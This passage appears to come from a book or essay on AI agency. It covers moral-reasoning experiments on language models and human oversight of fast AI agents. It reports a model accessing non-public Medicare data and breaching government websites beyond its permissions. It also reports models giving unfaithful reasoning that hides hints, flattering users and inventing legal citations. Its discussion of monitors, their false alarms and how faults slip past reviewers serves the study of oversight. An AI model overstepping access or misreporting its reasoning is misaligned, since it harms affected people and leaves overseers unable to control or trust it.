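Goal-directedness comes first, because something without goals cannot score on the other dimensions. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has goals, since saying that it "wants" the right answer does not help anyone predict what it will do. Much the same is true of the parole program, so on Dung's account it is not an agent at all.

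Dung measures efficacy by whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or absent. By that measure, the insurer's claims program has no efficacy because a doctor signs every refusal, even though she signs whatever the program marks. An insurer could therefore lower its program's score by adding a signature that changes nothing. A better measure would be how often the person's judgment changes the decision.

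Intentionality is the dimension closest to moral agency. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them. It must be able to use its beliefs in pursuit of different goals and must adjust them to new evidence. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed, for example, can use that belief to get to work, direct a visitor or avoid the crowd. These conditions do not include consciousness, whereas Himma held that deliberation requires it. Dung does not claim to have refuted that view, and describes the idea that intentional action does not depend on consciousness as a controversial assumption that makes the account more useful.

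Dung also deliberately sets moral agency aside, treating it as a special kind of agency that involves acting on moral reasons. A high score on all five dimensions would therefore not make a system a moral agent. Such a system might plan for weeks and reflect on its reasons without giving any weight to the people it harms.

### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that better language models will never be governed by norms, however large they become. The argument concerns how developers build them, not what they feel:

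1. A system is governed by norms only if there are limits that it will not trade for anything, and only if it can stop when it is about to cross one.
2. Developers train language models to maximise a single score that combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else they want.
3. Anything in a single score can lose to enough of something else, and a system that maximises the score never really stops but moves to the next best option.
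4. So language models cannot be governed by norms.

Suppose accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score. A model that maximises the total will give up accuracy as soon as an inaccurate answer gains 101 extra points for pleasing the user. Sarma contrasts this with a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating from the bad readings, while the pilot stops because it would be wrong to continue, without first working out whether stopping scores more.

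Sarma thinks this explains why language models flatter their users, give reasons that had no part in their conclusions, and make up facts. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked it whether the decisions were real, it said they were. In Sarma's view, training a model to refuse certain requests does not help, because the refusal is only one more weighted factor that a clever prompt can outweigh. A separate filter that blocks bad answers only controls the model from outside.

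The arithmetic in the third step is doubtful. If pleasing the user can never earn more than 10 points for an answer, and a lie always loses 100, pleasing the user can never make up for a lie. The score is still a single number, but the model behaves in every situation as if honesty came first. In reply to a similar suggestion, Sarma says that a heavily weighted preference is still only a preference. That may be so, but the claim is then about what lies behind the behaviour rather than what the model will do.

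The score shapes the model during training, but the finished model does not usually use it. When it answers Paul's letter, it calculates which words are likely to come next. Natural selection also favoured a single quantity, the number of offspring left, yet it produced people who keep promises at great personal sacrifice. Sarma would answer that people have something outside the process of maximising. But the argument was supposed to settle whether training has produced anything like that in a model.

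People also give way under pressure. If yielding to a strong enough incentive shows that a system has no real limits, then someone who lies to save her job was never governed by a norm against lying. Sarma allows that human agents exercise the ability to different degrees, depending on expertise and workload. It is unclear why a model that usually refuses but sometimes gives in to a clever prompt should be treated differently.

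Sarma admits that outsiders could show that a machine lacks the required mechanism but could never show that it has it. Much the same applied to Sparrow's requirement of remorse. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about reliability. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a forbidden answer may be very unlikely without being impossible. We would trust a person who broke her word once in 100,000 times, but at that rate a model that handles a million conversations a day would give about ten forbidden answers daily.

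The argument also has an odd consequence for people. Sarma thinks that reviewers under tight quotas turn into optimisers who only clear the queue, and may eventually lose the capacity to stop. The insurer's doctor fits this description fairly well. But if she lost that capacity completely, she would no longer be an agent by Sarma's definition, and the insurer would have made her less blameworthy by overworking her. Sarma adds that better working conditions can restore the capacity.

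### Whether artificial systems act at all

The arguments so far assume that a language model acts when it answers. Wong (2025) complains that the literature contains ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but no discussion of whether, or how, such systems could act. Floridi's 2023 paper is one example.

The question matters because not everything that happens through a body or a machine is an action. Kicking a ball is an action, but the kick of your leg when a doctor taps your knee is not. Both movements have causes inside you and change the world, so success and effects, on which Floridi's definition depends heavily, are not enough to tell them apart. Learning does not clearly make the difference either, since a person's immune system learns to fight a virus, and we would not say that she fought it deliberately.

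In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier replies to Floridi, who holds that language models are agents without intelligence. Van Lier proposes a narrower use of "agent", for something that things can be "up to", as it is up to you whether to kick a ball. Van Lier disagrees that language models have no intelligence, but doubts that they are agents.

Dung partly avoids Wong's complaint by openly assuming that artificial agents are possible, since an account of agency that ruled out machines from the start could not describe the differences between them. This is a sensible way to begin a comparison, but the comparison cannot then count as evidence that machines act. That limit may not matter to engineers. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing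 subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. A company can sell an "agent" in that sense even if Wong's question has no answer. Moral agency does depend on that question, because a machine that cannot act cannot act wrongly.

### People's ratings of moral advice

Experiments can test the premise that language models recognise moral reasons, though they cannot settle what action is. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults read pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers then told them that a computer had written one of each pair, the participants identified which one more often than expected by chance.

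In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o give advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. About 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

These results count against Purves and colleagues' claim that programs cannot exercise good moral judgment because such judgment cannot be reduced to rules. Nobody wrote rules for those 50 dilemmas, and the advice was at least good enough to impress readers. The results also bear on Sparrow's view that moral advice gets its weight from the life of the person who gives it. Readers who did not know the source gave the machine's advice considerable weight, though Sparrow could reply that they would stop doing so if they learned that the adviser had no life experience.

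But the ratings measure which advice people like. A columnist may have to tell a reader that she has behaved badly, and raters may prefer something gentler, so a slight advantage in ratings is weak evidence that GPT-4o judged better than Appiah.

### When the wording changes the verdict

A better test is to change one detail of a case and see whether the answer changes when it should. Paul's file could provide several such tests.

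| Change | What a good judge would do |
|---|---|
| He moved to avoid the police, not to nurse his mother | Reconsider |
| The options have the labels A and B instead of 1 and 2 | Give the same verdict |
| The question is "Should he stay in prison?" instead of "Should he go free?" | Give the same verdict, so "yes" becomes "no" |
| His victim asks for advice instead of his brother | Give the same verdict, perhaps in different words |

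Language models have often failed tests like the last three. Vera Demberg and colleagues at Saarland University reported in 2025 that several models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, could reverse their choice in a moral dilemma when only the labels or the order of the options changed.

In the same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models from 2024, including GPT-4o, with Americans. In their first study, 285 people and the models answered 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, reversed the wording of the questions. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded.

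A tendency like this guarantees contradictions. Suppose a model answers "no" to 70 of 100 questions, and "no" to 60 when the same questions are reversed. It must have answered "no" both times to at least 30 of them, advising against both acting and not acting. Cheung and colleagues traced the tendency to the stage when developers adjust a model to be a good chatbot. That fits Sarma's suspicion that training for approval distorts judgment, but it also suggests developers could train the fault away, which Sarma would not expect.

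A language model's moral judgment can depend as much on who asks as on how they ask. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues presented 11 models with moral conflicts, with the user speaking first as one party and then as the other. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

These failures weaken the case for moral agency, because they show that something other than moral reasons often determined the answer. They do not destroy it, since wording also misleads people, and we still regard them as moral agents. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. 72% chose the safer programme when told it would "save" 200 people, but only 22% did when told that 400 would "die" under it.

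### Good answers and moral competence

A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, its written reasoning often left the hint out. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Most of the questions were not about morality, but the result matters for any argument that relies on the reasons models give. A reader of either model's reasoning would usually not have learned why the answer had changed. People also misreport their reasons, but a parole board that relied on such explanations would still be misled.

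In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Nature* that researchers distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate reasoning from its training data, so they recommended testing it on unusual cases that resemble familiar ones only on the surface. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A model that objects to this as incest has matched a pattern, because no incest takes place. A competent model might discuss what it would mean for the child that the same man is both biological father and grandfather.

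The article was a plan for research and did not report that any model had passed. A benchmark from October 2025 by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues is a partial version of such a test because it grades the reasoning as well as the verdict. It has 1,000 moral scenarios, with over 23,000 points that experts thought good reasoning should include or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they reasoned about these scenarios. None of the experiments described here used a model released in 2026. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume so from their progress in other subjects.

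Suppose a later model passes every test that Haas and colleagues have in mind. It reconsiders Paul's case when the facts change, ignores the labels, and notices when a new exception is justified. The argument that moral judgment cannot exist in a machine would then be very hard to maintain, and Véliz would have been wrong to doubt that engineers could build such a program. But she could still say that the model has never felt anything, and Himma could still say that it is not conscious, since neither claimed that this must show in the answers. Passing these tests also would not answer Hakli and Mäkelä's argument from history, because the developers would have chosen which moral answers to reward and could train the next version to prefer different ones.

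## 2025 and 2026: whether people can supervise fast AI agents

A language model that can discuss Paul's case can also work as an agent, writing software or handling accounts for hours at a time. Companies that use such agents usually expect a person to supervise them. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied how people supervise automated systems in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and found several reasons why people do it badly.

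### What automation does to the person watching

Designers often automate a plant because they consider its human operators unreliable. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that the designers still leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may become a beginner again. Such an operator also loses the feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who must take over at once doesn't have that time. In terms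 of the time condition, automation increases the time a person needs to understand a problem, even if the process runs no faster.

Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

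If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgment was not good enough to run the process, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

She recommended that operators practice regularly, at the real controls or on a simulator, and noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they so rarely have to step in. About 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

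### Experiments on checking a machine's advice

Automation bias is easier to measure than lost skill. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students operate a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the computer missed an event, the students using it responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. Students with the computer also followed many of its wrong recommendations, even though instruments they knew to be reliable showed otherwise.

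Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. In 2024, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but in 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

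In 2025, Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias. They found that the bias depends partly on people's expertise, how well they understand AI and how much work it takes to verify its advice. Very technical or misleading explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that a person and an AI system together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the stronger of the two and to hurt when the AI was. The first pattern fits the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who knew things about families that the risk score left out. The second is less encouraging for people who have to check an agent that writes better code than they do.

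### Twice as much code

Software companies keep unusually good records of what people check. Programmers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it into the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

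By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025, counting only the 564 developers with at least three active months. The company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
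| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

For every 1,000 changes in early 2025, there were therefore 3,100 by April 2026. If the percentages in the table apply to these totals, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 110 to 992. The number with a reviewer's comments also rose, from 390 to 651. So people were reviewing at least as much as before, but they could not keep up with the extra work, as the throughput condition would predict.

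Even so, the company merged almost as large a share of its changes as before, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. The merge rate is poor evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers will merge nearly anything. The reversal rate is better evidence, because programmers would probably have had to undo more changes if a lot of bad code had got through. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

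They also caution that these rates miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and that is less likely if nobody has read the code. Review also spreads knowledge of a program among colleagues, so without it a company could keep the same rate of reversals for years while fewer and fewer of its staff understood its software.

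A less comfortable explanation for the flat rates is that the human reviews never caught many of the faults that lead to reversals, or that the AI tools catch them just as well. Either way, the company may have lost little by giving up some of those reviews. The data don't show which explanation is right.

Public software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person and an AI tool together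 were closed without explicit review.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript code. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and now employs Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust.

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In May 2026, after 11 days of work, Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude had worked on it at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies finished a first version in about two days, but none of it would compile, and fixing about 1,600 errors took another 12 hours.

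Reading code properly is much slower. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for code reviews, at which people caught more than half of the defects. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends staying below 500 lines an hour.

| | At 200 lines an hour | At 500 lines an hour |
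|---|---|---|
| Reading the 535,496 old lines | 2,677 hours | 1,071 hours |
| Reading the 1,009,272 added lines | 5,046 hours | 2,019 hours |
| People needed to read the added lines in 11 eight-hour days | 58 | 23 |

At the slower rate, one engineer could have read 17,600 lines in those 11 days, or less than 2% of what Claude added. The engineer would have needed six and a half hours to read one minute of Claude's fastest output.

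Sumner did not try to read it all. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then mostly watched for mistakes. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. At least two other copies of Claude were told to look for faults in each piece of code. He checked that these reviewers were catching real differences and compared a lot of the old and new code himself. He merged the change only after Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, passed on every type of computer Bun supports.

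Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The new version also fixed 128 older bugs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. But the figures come from Sumner, whose employer sells the model that did the work.

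This is a good example of a person supervising fast agents without following each step. Sumner decided in advance what the code had to do, much as an exchange sets trading limits, and he could have refused to merge it. He also accepted that a change this large would break something. If one of the 19 regressions had crashed a customer's server, he would clearly have been the person responsible.

But he had advantages that most supervisors lack. He knew the program well, had a working original to compare with the translation, and already had the tests. Merging the change did not release it to the public, so his team had more time to find faults. Someone who asks agents for a new program must decide what it should do and then write or check the tests.

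### When approval becomes a reflex

Many people who supervise agents have no such tests. They have a window that keeps asking for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of supervision wears away the abilities it requires. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its user can review them, and keeps asking her to approve the next step.
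2. Nearly all the requests are routine, so she begins to approve them by habit.
3. Because the agent does the work, she gets out of practice and loses track of what it is doing.
4. So when a harmful request comes, she is less able to recognise it than when she started.

Suppose an agent asks its human supervisor for permission 120 times a day, and one request in 6,000 would do serious harm if approved. On average, the supervisor will see such a request once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Even if she is still alert, she may no longer know the work well enough to see what is wrong.

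Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train new agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the next agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage careful reading.

Bainbridge and later research on automation support the third step. The evidence about AI agents is more recent and thinner, and includes programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This difference makes agents harder to supervise, but people may still learn to do it.

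Their remedies fall into several groups:

- Making people think: the user writes down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, and the agent stops for explicit verification before any step with serious consequences.
- Saving attention: the agent may do some things without asking, and presents related actions together so that the user can judge them as a whole.
- Checking the checker: the company watches for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and plants known errors to see whether reviewers find them.
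- Changing the job: reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI, and nobody sets them targets that reward quick approval.

Planted errors can also help a company estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. Suppose it plants 20, and a reviewer finds five of them along with ten real ones. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, she found about a quarter of the real ones too, so there were about 40 and she missed about 30.

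Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is less of a problem if reviewers know that the company plants errors and removes them afterwards, and reviewers who approve everything should probably trust the system a little less.

Cigna's doctors also approved decisions in groups, so grouping actions helps only if the reviewer reads what is in each group. Most of the remedies also make supervision slower or more expensive, and removing output targets would conflict with the goal of the company that He and colleagues studied. Article 14 of the AI Act intends overseers to be aware of automation bias, but even those who are aware of it still need time to check.

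### Who answered for the Medicare case

In 2026, an OpenAI model acted before anyone could approve or refuse the action. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives most of the dates of the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An unreleased OpenAI model accessed Medicare statistics that were not public |
| August | OpenAI found out while reviewing incidents from training |
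| 10 September | OpenAI told the government by writing to a publicly available email address |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches of several government websites |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney |

OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records. The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. By then, OpenAI had known for at least ten days, and possibly as long as 40.

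Speed may explain why nobody at OpenAI stopped the model on 18 June, but it cannot explain the company's silence after August. People there knew what had happened and had time to report it, so they met both the control and the knowledge conditions for responsibility for the delay. Any blame for the access itself would have to be derivative, depending on what OpenAI should have expected when it decided how closely to watch the model. OpenAI had less warning in June than it would have had a month later, because its agents did not break into Hugging Face until July.

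SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported the company's apology a week before the hearing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and Kwon apologised again in person. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

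KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports another of his explanations, that staff had treated the matter as technical and so contacted technical staff instead of ministers. He said OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and had told the New South Wales government about another case within 48 hours.

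At the hearing, a senior person explained the company's conduct, accepted criticism and said what would change, which is the kind of answerability Paul never got. But the hearing did not establish who, if anyone, was personally to blame for the delay. The government set up a task force to investigate and was considering whether the access had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra too.

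The Australian government could question OpenAI only because OpenAI had told it what happened. Mandatory reporting would make governments less reliant on companies' goodwill, but companies still couldn't report incidents they hadn't noticed.

### Whether machines should watch machines

Other machines could monitor the agents, as OpenAI's new alarm does. The company has also used AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of its records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so people could not have read all those records.

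Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, agree that AI monitors would be more effective at this scale, but describe several difficulties. Recording everything that agents do is expensive, and different companies often hold different parts of the record. Running the monitors also costs money, though Anthropic reduced the extra computing for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by checking everything quickly and running the more demanding analysis only on what looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies take a similar approach and monitor agents most closely where mistakes would do the most harm, so an agent that checks loan applications needs closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings.

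People still have to judge much of what the monitors flag. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95 of these but also flags 1% of the harmless actions, so it raises about 10,100 alarms a day, and fewer than one in 100 is real. If a person needs three minutes to review each alarm, the bank needs 64 full-time reviewers. If the monitor flags only one harmless action in 10,000, it raises about 195 alarms a day, and two reviewers are enough.

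A sufficiently accurate monitor can therefore solve the throughput problem. If it can also block actions by itself, it can solve the latency problem, though it will sometimes block harmless ones. But in both versions of the example, the monitor misses five harmful actions a day, and no reviewer sees them. Bainbridge raised this difficulty when she asked who notices that an alarm has stopped working.

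A second monitor may help less than people expect. Two monitors that each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. Sumner gave each reviewing copy of Claude only the finished code, without the writer's reasoning, which may have made the reviewer's mistakes more independent. But the writers and reviewers were copies of the same kind of model, and 19 regressions got past all of them and the tests.

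Using automated monitors does not change who can be responsible, because a monitor is no more a moral agent than the AI agent it watches. The same is true of a machine that watches the monitor. Monitors can still be useful, as smoke alarms are. But people have to decide what a monitor looks for, how many mistakes are acceptable and whether it may stop an action by itself, and they can be responsible for those decisions, as with trading limits.

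They can also decide not to run the agents at all. Bainbridge thought that a process that could fail within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, whatever that cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.
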